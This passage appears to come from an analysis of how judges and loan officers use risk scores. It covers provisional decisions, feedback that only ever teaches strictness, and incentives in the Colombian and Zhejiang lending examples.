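The Colombian result may carry over better than the others, because it depends on people knowing that someone will compare their decision with a score. A judge who must enter a provisional decision before seeing the score may read the file more carefully. But BancaMia's committee members decided in front of colleagues and a boss, while a judge usually decides alone, so the effect could be weaker unless the provisional decision goes on the record.

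This effect would also complicate the trial of judges' overrides suggested earlier. Judges who know that a score may follow their provisional decision could take more care in every case, even when no score appears. Only judges who never see scores would decide without that pressure, so the trial would need enough of them for a reliable comparison.

Courts could also give judges some of the feedback that lenders get, such as a monthly list of the people they released who then missed court. But the list would leave out jailed people who would have come back to court, so judges could learn from it only to be stricter. The Zhejiang company's default rate also leaves out good applicants whom officers refused, but the company rewards officers for the number of loans they make, which encourages them to approve more. A court would need its own way to discourage excessive strictness, such as using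 the records of more lenient judges to estimate how many people each judge had jailed needlessly.
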